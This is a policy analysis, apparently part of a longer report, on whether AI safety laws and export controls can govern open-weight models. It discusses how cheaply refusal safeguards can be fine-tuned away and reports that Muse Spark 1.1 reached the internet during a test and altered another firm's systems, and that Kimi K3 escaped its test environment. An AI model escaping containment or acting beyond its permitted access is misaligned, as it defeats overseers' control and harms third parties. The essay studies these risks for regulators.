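His reply is strongest for organisations like that hospital, which have old equipment and few security staff. It fits Hugging Face less well, because the company had experts who could set up a new model in the middle of an attack. A closed developer could also check who such experts are and give them a version with fewer refusals. This would have prevented the blocked requests without giving criminals the same model, but only if the developer had approved Hugging Face before the attack and Hugging Face had been willing to send it the data.

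## Do today's safety laws cover open-weight models?

Developers chose to adopt most of the safeguards described so far, but governments in Europe, the United States and China have begun to impose safety duties. Whether open weights offer a way around these duties depends on whether the rules bind the original developer and people who modify the model, and on whether anyone can still carry out the duties once the weights are public.

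| Regime | Original developer of an open-weight model | Someone who modifies it | Duties once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Bound, with extra safety duties for the most advanced models | Normally bound only if they use over a third of the original training computing | Continue, but nobody can monitor private copies |
| California's SB 53 | Bound if training took more than 10²⁶ operations | Bound only if their own training passes that line | Mostly publishing and reporting, which remain possible |
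| US voluntary review | Reportedly exempt | Reportedly exempt | None |
| China's rules on generative AI services | Bound if it offers a public service in China | Bound if they offer one | Apply to the service, not to the downloaded file |

### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video.

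Developers of these models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documents for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model and, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence need only the copyright policy and the summary.

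To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. Some developers of open-weight models don't qualify because their licences forbid commercial use or require large companies to ask for separate permission. A developer can still qualify if it checks downloaders' identities or forbids particularly dangerous uses, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly.

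The exemption reduces paperwork but doesn't remove the main safety duties. Those apply to models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, and such models don't qualify for the exemption. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

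A developer can't avoid these duties by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission accepts evidence that a model isn't among the most capable, but not the argument that refusal training has made a capable model safe. This makes sense for open-weight models, since a user can undo that training and keep the capabilities.

The rules also cover foreign developers who give their models away. Uploading a model to a public site where Europeans can download it counts as placing it on the EU market, and the developer remains responsible even if another company runs the site. A Chinese company that publishes weights on Hugging Face can therefore have the same duties as a European one.

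A strong open-weight model can stay below the computing threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, little more than half the threshold, yet the model scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. But it has to decide case by case, whereas models above the threshold are covered automatically.

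The Act also applies to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, a level the Commission expects to rise. A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ operations could therefore argue that the model is no longer among the most advanced. This argument gets easier to make as closed models improve, even though criminals could do just as much harm with the open-weight model as before.

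### The one-third rule

Someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it under the Act only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third as much computing as training the original model.

Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute than training it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight for each token. Kimi K3 has about 104 billion active weights per token. Suppose Moonshot trained it on 16 trillion tokens and someone fine-tunes it on 10 million to remove its refusals. Both token counts are invented.

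- Original training: 6 × 104 billion × 16 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations.
- One third of that: about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
- Removing the refusals: 6 × 104 billion × 10 million ≈ 6.2 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The modifier could do this about 530,000 times before reaching the threshold. The number of weights cancels out, so the rule amounts to a limit on tokens, and the modifier would become responsible for the model only after training it on more than 5.3 trillion of them.

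Attacks that use much more training also fall below the threshold. The attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens. A third of those models' original 550 billion training tokens would be about 183 billion, or 600 times as many. Williams and colleagues report that fine-tuning to improve a model's abilities typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute, which is less than about 3% of what the rule allows.

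If a modifier doesn't know how much computing the original developer used, the Commission instead uses a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. Removing Kimi K3's refusals in the example would take less than a five-thousandth of even the lower figure.

The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its test and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without a heavy burden. This is sensible for a clinic that fine-tunes a model to write notes in its own format. But the rule measures how much work a modification took, and removing safeguards is dangerous partly because it takes little work.

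The Act might still address the problem in two ways. First, the one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that removing the safeguards of a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk. Second, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The other way is through the original developer. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a modification above it will change the risk. This seems to imply that the developer should foresee smaller changes, including the removal of refusals. If so, the developer of an open-weight model with systemic risk should assess both the version it publishes and a copy without refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

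### Keeping the duties after release

Under the Act, developers must assess and reduce a model's systemic risks from the start of its main training run until people stop using it. A developer can keep testing an open-weight model after release and publish improved versions. But it can't update or monitor private copies, and it learns of incidents involving them only if someone reports them. Protecting the weights from theft has no purpose once they are public.

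The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some covered security, outside testing and how developers monitor their models after release.

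Chinese companies also received requests for information, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). This shows that the Commission intends to apply the Act to them, although a request is not a finding that a company has broken the law. Arab48 says more than 30 companies answered questions about safety and security, whereas Mondaq says the requests to more than 30 companies concerned training data and copyright. It is therefore unclear how many developers have had to explain their safety measures.

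Open weights make one part of enforcement easier, because a regulator can test the model without the developer's help. The EU's Joint Research Centre is evaluating Chinese open-weight models on its own protected computers, without negotiating special access with their developers, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency is also testing several. The results could show that a developer understated a risk, but by then the model would already be public.

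A foreign developer can also shift its duties to a company that builds its model into a product for Europeans, provided the developer first released the model outside the EU and clearly excluded its use in the EU. A German software firm might then have to assess the systemic risks of a model whose training data it has never seen. That burden would discourage law-abiding firms from using the model, but it would not affect a criminal who downloaded it.

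### State laws in America

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has no exemption for open-weight models. It applies to developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The law's definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so publishing the weights counts as deploying the model.

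A covered developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. If its annual revenue is over $500 million, it must also publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks.

A developer can do nearly all of this for an open-weight model, because SB 53 requires disclosure rather than any particular safeguard. Even its cybersecurity provision covers only weights the developer hasn't released. The law therefore creates few costs that a downloader could escape, but it also does little to stop misuse of a downloaded model.

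The threshold of 10²⁶ operations excludes more open-weight models than any exemption would. By Epoch's estimate, Moonshot would have had to train Kimi K2.5 with about 17 times as much computing for it to be covered. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which is more speculative, is also below the threshold. By the same rule of thumb as before, Kimi K3 would reach the threshold only after training on about 160 trillion tokens.

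The law barely applies to people who modify models. The computing counted for a model includes any later fine-tuning by its developer, but a person counts as a frontier developer only if they used the required amount of computing themselves. Someone who uses 6.2 × 10¹⁸ operations to remove a model's refusals has used less than a ten-millionth of that amount.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, though with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million worth of computing. That provision addressed a weakness of computing thresholds, which distilled models can fall below because distillation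 needs so little computing.

### The federal review

In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary review of frontier models. The order asks companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the review would not apply to open-weight models, citing three people familiar with the policy.

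The government had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not check the exemption against an official text or see whether officials had changed it since August.

MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. Some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open-weight models in response to alleged distillation, which the campaign aimed to prevent. He thinks the campaign went too far, because opposing a ban on open models is no reason to exempt them from safety reviews.

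The exemption could also make a developer's obligations depend on how it plans to release a model. Meta offered Muse Spark 1.1 only through its own service. During a security test, a testing company's mistake let that model reach the internet, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to test the newer model less thoroughly just because people will be able to download it.

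A later agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, comes closer to covering open-weight models. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour during training and deployment, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They also promised internal checks, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee.

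Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the accord's signers agreed to hire an auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. These commitments concern how a company runs its safety work, so they could affect how Meta trains and tests a model whose weights it later publishes.

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. No Chinese developer signed it, so if the audits turned out to be expensive, Moonshot and Z.ai would avoid that expense while competing for many of the same customers.

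### China's rules

China's main rules for chatbots and similar products, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, took effect in August 2023. They apply to companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities. The rules don't cover a company that develops a model but doesn't offer it to the Chinese public.

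China's rules apply to whoever provides the service, regardless of who trained the model. A Chinese company that downloads GLM-5.2, modifies it and offers it as a public chatbot must follow them even if the modification took almost no computing. In this respect, China's approach covers modified models better than Europe's one-third rule, but it does not cover a company abroad or a criminal who runs a private copy.

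China's rules also have different aims. The Next Web cites Graham Webster of Stanford, who says the rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. A Chinese developer can therefore spend a substantial amount complying with domestic law without doing the safety work that an American or European regulator would want.

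### Is it pointless to review an open model?

One argument for the federal exemption is that testing an open-weight model achieves nothing. A reviewer might find that the model refuses to help with an attack, but a criminal will use a copy with the refusals removed. The developer would then have spent time and money on a test that doesn't measure how dangerous the criminal's copy is.

MacCarthy replies that ordinary use of a model also carries foreseeable risks. Security researchers say that Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems. Firms that run agents have their own reasons for wanting the agents to stay within their instructions, so they benefit if a review finds such a fault and the developer fixes it before release.

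A safety review can reduce harm from firms that run an open-weight model as published, even if criminals can easily remove the safeguards from their own copies. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 firms run the unaltered model and that each firm's agents have a 0.5% chance per year of breaking into another company's systems. That would mean about ten incidents a year, and a review that led the developer to halve the risk would prevent about five of them.

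MacCarthy's reply is convincing for accidents, but it does not justify a review that only counts how often an open-weight model refuses criminal requests. To learn about misuse, reviewers have to test a copy that does not refuse such requests. Those results remain valid after release, at least until someone improves the model further.

A review can directly prevent misuse only if a bad result affects the release. MacCarthy therefore wants governments to ban models that fail review, which raises separate enforcement problems.

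### Duties for people who modify models

An obvious response to people removing safeguards after release is to regulate those people. Williams and colleagues suggest a narrower test than one based on the amount of computing. A downstream developer would have duties if the original model was already regulated and they knowingly and significantly altered its safeguards. They would also have duties if they had another reason to believe their changes might create an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the original developer.

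Anyone covered would have to register with a regulator and explain what they had changed and why. They would then have to show either that the changes did not make the model unacceptably risky or that they had taken measures against the risk, such as running the model only in a restricted environment.

This would work reasonably well for a security company that removes a model's refusals so that it can analyse malicious code. The company could register, keep the altered model on isolated computers and limit who may use it. Europe's one-third rule would not apply to the company because it would have used too little computing.

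A hospital that accidentally weakens a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on patient notes would probably not be covered at first, because it did not do so knowingly. Fining the hospital would do little good if its staff had no way to notice the problem. Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for such cases and want original developers to say which modifications are likely to be dangerous.

The proposal would be less effective against people who mean to cause harm. Someone who publishes an altered model under a false name would be legally required to register but doesn't intend to. A person who downloads that model and uses it unchanged isn't a downstream developer under Williams and colleagues' definition. One unregistered modifier could therefore supply thousands of users who have no duties under the rule. The proposal also leaves out models that were never subject to regulation, which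 could include a strong open-weight model below a computing threshold.

The number of models is another obstacle. Williams and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. If a regulator spent one hour on each, the work would take 450 people a full year. A narrow rule would reduce the work, but the regulator would still need a way to find the few dangerous modifications among the harmless ones.

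For this reason, Williams and colleagues would regulate the original developers first, who are fewer than those who modify models and have more money and expertise. Regulators could require them to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments and leave a margin for later improvements. For example, if a model becomes unacceptable when beginners succeed at a dangerous task 20% of the time, and modifications might raise that rate by 10 percentage points, the developer would treat 10% as its limit. Other measures, such as checking customers' identities or monitoring how they fine-tune a model, are mostly impractical once the weights are public.

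If the law placed duties only on original developers, a regulator also could not act directly against a downstream developer who made a model dangerous. A company might even set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the company itself was forbidden to do. The EU's guidelines partly prevent this by treating changes made on the original developer's behalf as part of the original model.

Liability law could cover some of the people these rules miss, since it imposes a general duty to take reasonable care. It has no computing threshold, and it creates no liability for the many modifications that never hurt anyone. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts.

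If a modified agent breaks into a supplier's network, the supplier may struggle to prove that the modification was the cause, because it may have no access to the model or its training records. Williams and colleagues mention a possible remedy, a legal presumption that the developer is responsible. The firm that modified the agent would then have to show that its changes did not cause the break-in. But if the presumption applied only to developers, a firm could avoid it by downloading a copy that someone else had already altered.

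## Could governments stop or delay the release of dangerous weights?

Today's safety laws mostly leave developers free to publish their models. A government that wants to keep a dangerous model's weights out of circulation has to intervene at some stage between the supply of chips for training the model and its use on someone's computer. Early intervention is more likely to work because it requires the cooperation of only a handful of companies, rather than everyone who has kept a copy.

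| Point of control | What a government could stop | For how long | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Some training by foreign developers | One to two months, or more if the restriction keeps tightening | Chipmakers, exporters and foreign data centres |
| Distillation | Bulk copying of closed models' answers | Unknown | Every closed developer worth copying, and the companies that resell access |
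| Decision to publish | The release itself | As long as the developer obeys | The developer and its own government |
| Download sites | Casual downloads | Hours, for a determined user | Sites in every country |
| Cloud hosts | Most business use and some misuse | As long as the rule lasts | Hosts in every country that customers can reach |
| Private hardware | Use of the largest models at home | Until hardware gets cheaper | Chip sellers and every owner |

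### Chips

Chinese developers can't legally buy the most advanced American chips, but they have been able to rent them abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting this. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 accelerators provide. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would help protect America's lead.

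To see how tight the limit is, suppose each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a typical rate in training. Then 750 H100s perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.

- Kimi K2.5, by Epoch AI's estimate: 5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁷ seconds, or about seven months.
- The largest Chinese training runs, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations: just over two years.

A developer that stayed under the limit at one data centre would therefore finish too late to compete. It could try to split the work among several centres, but the rule counts linked centres as one.

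The effect on the lag is smaller than this suggests, because most of China's computing power is inside the country. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented foreign chips could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If effective computing grows 15-fold a year, losing a quarter of it sets a developer back 1.3 months, and losing a third sets it back 1.8 months. A restriction would cause a longer delay if it also slowed the growth of Chinese computing. If hardware grew threefold a year instead of fivefold, Chinese developers would fall a further 2.3 months behind every year.

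All this assumes that the rule works. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims in a post on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. If he is right, the companies had already got around the older rules by smuggling or renting chips. The new rule depends on data centres checking who owns their customers.

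### Distillation

Closed developers can also make it harder to copy their models' answers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes measures Anthropic announced in October. Users can no longer edit a conversation's history, which some had done to extract Claude's reasoning. A two-stage detector looks for bulk copying, and Anthropic cuts suspected copiers' quotas, closes their accounts or charges them for requests that return nothing useful. The company says it has cut the amount of reasoning people can extract by 90% to 99%, and that its detector wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 1,000.

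These are Anthropic's own figures, and they measure how much text copiers can collect, not how much their models improve. A copier may need only a small part of the text it used to collect. It can also collect text from another American company with weaker defences, so Anthropic has asked other developers and cloud platforms to adopt similar defences.

If copying accounted for a tenth of Chinese developers' progress (an invented share) and the defences ended it completely, the lag would grow by 1.2 months a year. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the restrictions on chips and distillation as a serious threat to these companies. It is too early to see their effect on the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November, but Moonshot had presumably done most of the work before either restriction began.

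### The decision to publish

A model's developer decides whether to publish the weights, and the government with authority over that developer can forbid publication. After the weights are published, a single order could no longer keep the model from everyone.

#### What the United States did in June

The American government has shown that it can withdraw a closed model quickly. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to export Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The interruption was temporary, and by July Fable 5 accounted for 13% of spending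 on Vercel's gateway.

American policy had treated published weights differently. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that in January 2025, the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of some advanced closed models but exempted models with public weights. The government never enforced that rule, and the November chip rule formally rescinded it.

The difference has a practical basis, since nobody can withhold weights that have already been widely copied. But it also gives companies a reason to publish, because the government can shut down a company's whole business in a day if its weights are secret, but cannot shut down an equally capable model whose weights are public.

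A government order to stop or delay a release would have to arrive before the weights are uploaded. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, so a government that moved as fast as the Commerce Department did in June could have acted in time. But Moonshot is a Chinese company, so only the Chinese government could have given it that order.

#### What China proposed in October

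China has drafted a rule that would let it stop or delay the release of some model weights. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a company would need a licence to export a large model's weights, source code or training methods if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, had at least two trillion parameters, or placed in the world's top ten in public rankings. The ranking could be for overall performance or for a narrower category such as a specialised skill, usage or safety.

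| Test in the draft | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ operations | No; the largest Chinese training runs reach about a fifth of this | No, for the same reason |
| At least two trillion parameters | Yes, at 2.8 trillion | No |
| World's top ten on some measure | Yes; fourth overall in mid-July | Probably, for hacking |

Kimi K3 therefore meets two of the tests. Its ranking comes from the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, which uses the Artificial Analysis index. Only three other Chinese models have reached two trillion parameters, according to ChinaTalk. GLM-5.3 is not one of them, although its hacking skills worry people more. The size test is also easy to avoid, because a developer could build a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The ranking test is harder to avoid but vague, since the draft doesn't specify which rankings count.

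Reports disagree about whether the rule covers only models trained on "important data", which China's internet regulator defines as data whose leak could endanger such things as national security or public safety. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the rule as covering large or top-ranked models that developers trained on such data. If that condition applies to every model, Moonshot could argue that Kimi K3 falls outside the rule, though the newspaper gives Kimi K3 as an example of a model large enough to be covered.

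Meeting the tests would not stop Moonshot from publishing. China's commerce ministry says that it will grant licences automatically for open-source releases, in most cases as soon as a company files, and that the controls won't cover technology already in the public domain. The controls therefore won't apply to the weights of Kimi K3, which are already public, and Moonshot would only have to file for a licence to release its successor. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) quotes an analyst who finds it unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice.

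The draft also reverses the American approach of June. It lets foreigners use a Chinese model through an app or a paid service, but controls the transfer of the weights to a foreign company's servers. The Chinese design is better for limiting the bypass because a developer can still monitor a model that it hosts, though the automatic licence weakens it.

Preventing misuse is only part of China's purpose. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models mainly protect intellectual property. Other parts of the draft deal more directly with safety. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists a complete ban on exporting some AI technology for generating malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure. Officials could block the publication of a general model with strong hacking skills altogether if they decided it counted as such technology, though nothing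 so far suggests that they will.

#### After the consultation

The public consultation closed on 15 November. Five days later, the law firm Akin wrote that the scope of the controls remained unsettled, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as a proposal.

One part, which requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, took effect at once on 16 October. This has not held up releases for long. A Chinese state media account reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and then completed open-source releases, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 13 days later. Registration does give Beijing advance notice of each release, which it lacked before,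 and therefore a chance to object.

### After publication

Download sites could remove a model's files, but they would have to do it quickly. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1,560 GB, which a user with a connection of one gigabit per second can download in three and a half hours. Removing them the next morning would be too late to stop people with fast connections who had started right away, though it would still stop many curious people who hadn't yet downloaded them.

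Weights can spread even when a developer limits who may download them. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone had shared them on a public file-sharing network. A Chinese developer can also release weights through a Chinese download site, which American and European courts have no power over.

Companies that host models for customers are easier to regulate because they have offices, bank accounts and a reputation. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls on models but says the firms that provide access are well placed to deal with misuse. A US rule alone would cover a large share of the use of Chinese models, since American companies handle 44% of OpenRouter's traffic to them.

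Most law-abiding firms would comply with a ban on hosting or using a particular model. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) discusses a congressional report on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which all use Chinese open-weight models. These companies answered the investigators' questions in writing and in person, and would presumably obey a ban too. But a criminal could rent accelerators and load a private copy.

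The November chip rule shows how hard it would be to control private use through hardware. It doesn't cover access to fewer than about 750 H100s, but sixteen similar accelerators, about 2% of that number, can run Kimi K3. The Atlantic Council also describes new laptops with up to 128 GB of memory that can run models of about 120 billion parameters, the size of gpt-oss. A government could make the largest models awkward to run at home for a few years, but it can't inspect every laptop for smaller ones.

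### Washington's dispute over Chinese models

In July 2026, Washington debated whether to restrict Chinese models that people could already download. According to a New York Times report described in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, the White House favoured bans on particular models over a blanket ban, citing national security. Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and there was talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

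Technology companies answered with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft (2026) published. The letter argues that America's leadership will depend less on any one frontier model than on a strong open ecosystem that reaches every part of the economy. It says open weights give more people access to advanced AI, encourage competition and let Americans control the technology they rely on. It compares open weights to the shared software on which earlier generations of engineers built their companies.

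Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined later, although the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. The Decoder points out that most signers have a business interest in open models and that many would like to weaken Anthropic and OpenAI.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied that open models may pose a higher risk than closed ones. He called for testing all powerful models, in addition to the limits he proposed on distillation and chip sales.

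The two sides mostly argue about different things. The letter makes a good case that open weights as a whole are valuable, but this doesn't settle whether a company should publish a particular model that can attack a power grid. Amodei's proposals on chips and distillation might lengthen the lag, but they would not stop the release of a dangerous model that a Chinese company had already trained. Only a test before release could stop it, and an American test would not bind the company.

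By mid-October the US government had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor put their developers on its trade blacklist. Rogin and Frankel found in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that most officials saw a threat but disagreed about how to respond. In November, developers in China were still worried about a ban, according to Singh.

Congress has focused on what the government itself buys. A House bill would stop federal agencies from using models made by "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on them. The Senate's draft defence bill names ten Chinese developers and also covers models derived from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation or merging. Covering derived models closes a loophole, since anyone can alter a model slightly and rename it. But officials would have to prove where a model came from, and the methods for doing so are not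 yet reliable.

These bills protect government computers from Chinese models. They hardly affect the bypass, because criminals aren't government suppliers. The congressional report that Uren discusses recommends that the United States also build better open-weight models. This could make American firms less dependent on China. But if the new models were better than the Chinese ones and carried no safety requirement, they would shorten the lag.

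### Release tests and delays

Several proposals would leave most open-weight models alone and hold back only the dangerous ones.

#### Passing a test first

Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which a model's openness depends on a risk assessment and on demonstrated safety. A developer might publish a harmless translation model immediately, give a stronger model only to approved laboratories, and keep on its own servers a model that could help a beginner make a virus. MacCarthy, in Tech Policy Press, also rejects a general ban but does not reject safety duties.

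A test like this puts the burden on the models that pose the danger, provided that testers also examine a copy without refusals. Regulators would find it hard to decide what counts as too dangerous while other countries keep publishing weights. If they measure only marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what is already available, a model that fails in March will pass in June once a foreign company has published an equivalent. The test then only delays release until the foreign company publishes. If regulators use a fixed limit instead, the American model stays closed while people download the foreign one.

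#### Waiting

A required delay is simpler because regulators wouldn't have to agree on how dangerous a model was. For example, a government could forbid developers from publishing a model's weights until six months after a closed model first reached the same level of capability. But harmless models would be delayed too, and someone would have to decide when two models were equally capable.

Z.ai planned to voluntarily delay the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and Interconnects expected the delay to last about two weeks. Researchers were counting GLM-5.3 among open-weight models by October, so any delay lasted at most a couple of months, but this doesn't confirm the two-week estimate.

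At the earlier example's rate of 15% a month, a two-week delay would let defenders repair only about 8% of their remaining weaknesses. A short delay is most useful when a few companies maintain the software at risk and can test the model before anyone else. It would do little for a hospital that takes months to install an update.

#### An agreement among companies

Developers could also agree among themselves to wait. In the United States, antitrust law is an obstacle, because an agreement between competitors to hold back a product looks like a cartel. A government could offer the companies an exemption in exchange for safety commitments and outside supervision.

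The agreement would need supervision, because closed developers gain customers when a free competitor is delayed and so would have a reason to call many open-weight models dangerous. The exemption would need to cover only named dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and someone other than the companies would have to judge whether a model posed them. Even then, the agreement would mostly restrain American developers, who don't currently publish the strongest open-weight models.

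### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a rule that requires government approval before publication faces a constitutional objection. Courts are very suspicious of such rules, known as prior restraints on speech, and have applied the same reasoning to software.

In the 1990s the US government required export licences for encryption programs, including their source code. A federal appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) that this was an unlawful prior restraint. The full court withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

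This reasoning applies less clearly to weights. A programmer can read source code and learn how a method works, but nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers that way. The government would argue that a weights file is closer to a machine than to an essay. A researcher could answer that scientists learn from weights by studying and altering them, and that they share their results by publishing weights.

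A ban on downloading Chinese models might also conflict with Americans' right to receive foreign ideas. The Supreme Court upheld this right in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), a case about communist propaganda sent by post. But in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), it allowed Congress to force the sale of a Chinese-owned app because of the data the app collected. A narrow restriction on a model that testers had shown to be dangerous would probably have a better chance in court than a general licensing system. Restrictions on chips and distillation largely avoid the problem, because they don't forbid anyone to publish.

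### The sovereignty objection

Other countries have their own reason to oppose limits on publication. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the possible loss of open weights as a matter of AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to run and adapt advanced AI without another country's permission. Many governments that can't afford to train a frontier model can download one.

Several governments already back models built on Chinese open weights. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, which Japan's national AI programme helped to fund, is built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's main national model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen. If their only alternative were a closed American model, these countries would depend on the US government, which cut off foreign users of two such models overnight in June.

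Open weights give them less independence than this suggests. Japan can keep DeepSeek V3 indefinitely, but it will get the next version only if Beijing approves the release or at least doesn't block it. The same article notes that China could start to ration the models it now gives away, and the October draft would give it the legal means to do so.

A limit on publication would therefore be easier for these countries to accept if it came with guaranteed access. For instance, their governments could receive a copy of a restricted model to run on guarded computers for hospitals and public services. However, each additional copy would add to the risk of theft, and a government that feared being cut off might still prefer a model that anyone can download.

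### An agreement with a country missing

An international agreement could cover the publication of weights as well as the training and use of models. Critics object that a single country outside the agreement could undo it. An essay in Just Security argues similarly that if the United States alone shut down its open-weight development, China would probably not slow down, and the rest of the world would build on Chinese models instead.

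Raschka's figures for 3 December 2026 put the lag at 93 days for the best Chinese open-weight model and 177 days for the best American one, which shows how unevenly the power to change the lag is divided. The last column applies the earlier formula to a requirement that slows closed developers by 25%, assuming nothing is copied.

| Who had kept their models closed | Lag on 3 December | How long a 25% slowdown could last |
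|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 93 days | About 12 months |
| American developers only | 93 days | About 12 months |
| Chinese developers only | Up to 177 days | Up to 23 months |
| Both | Depends on the rest of the world | Depends on the rest of the world |

By this measure, an American ban on publishing weights would not have lengthened the lag, while a Chinese ban could have nearly doubled it. The figure of 177 days is an upper limit because a third country might have had a better model than the best American one.

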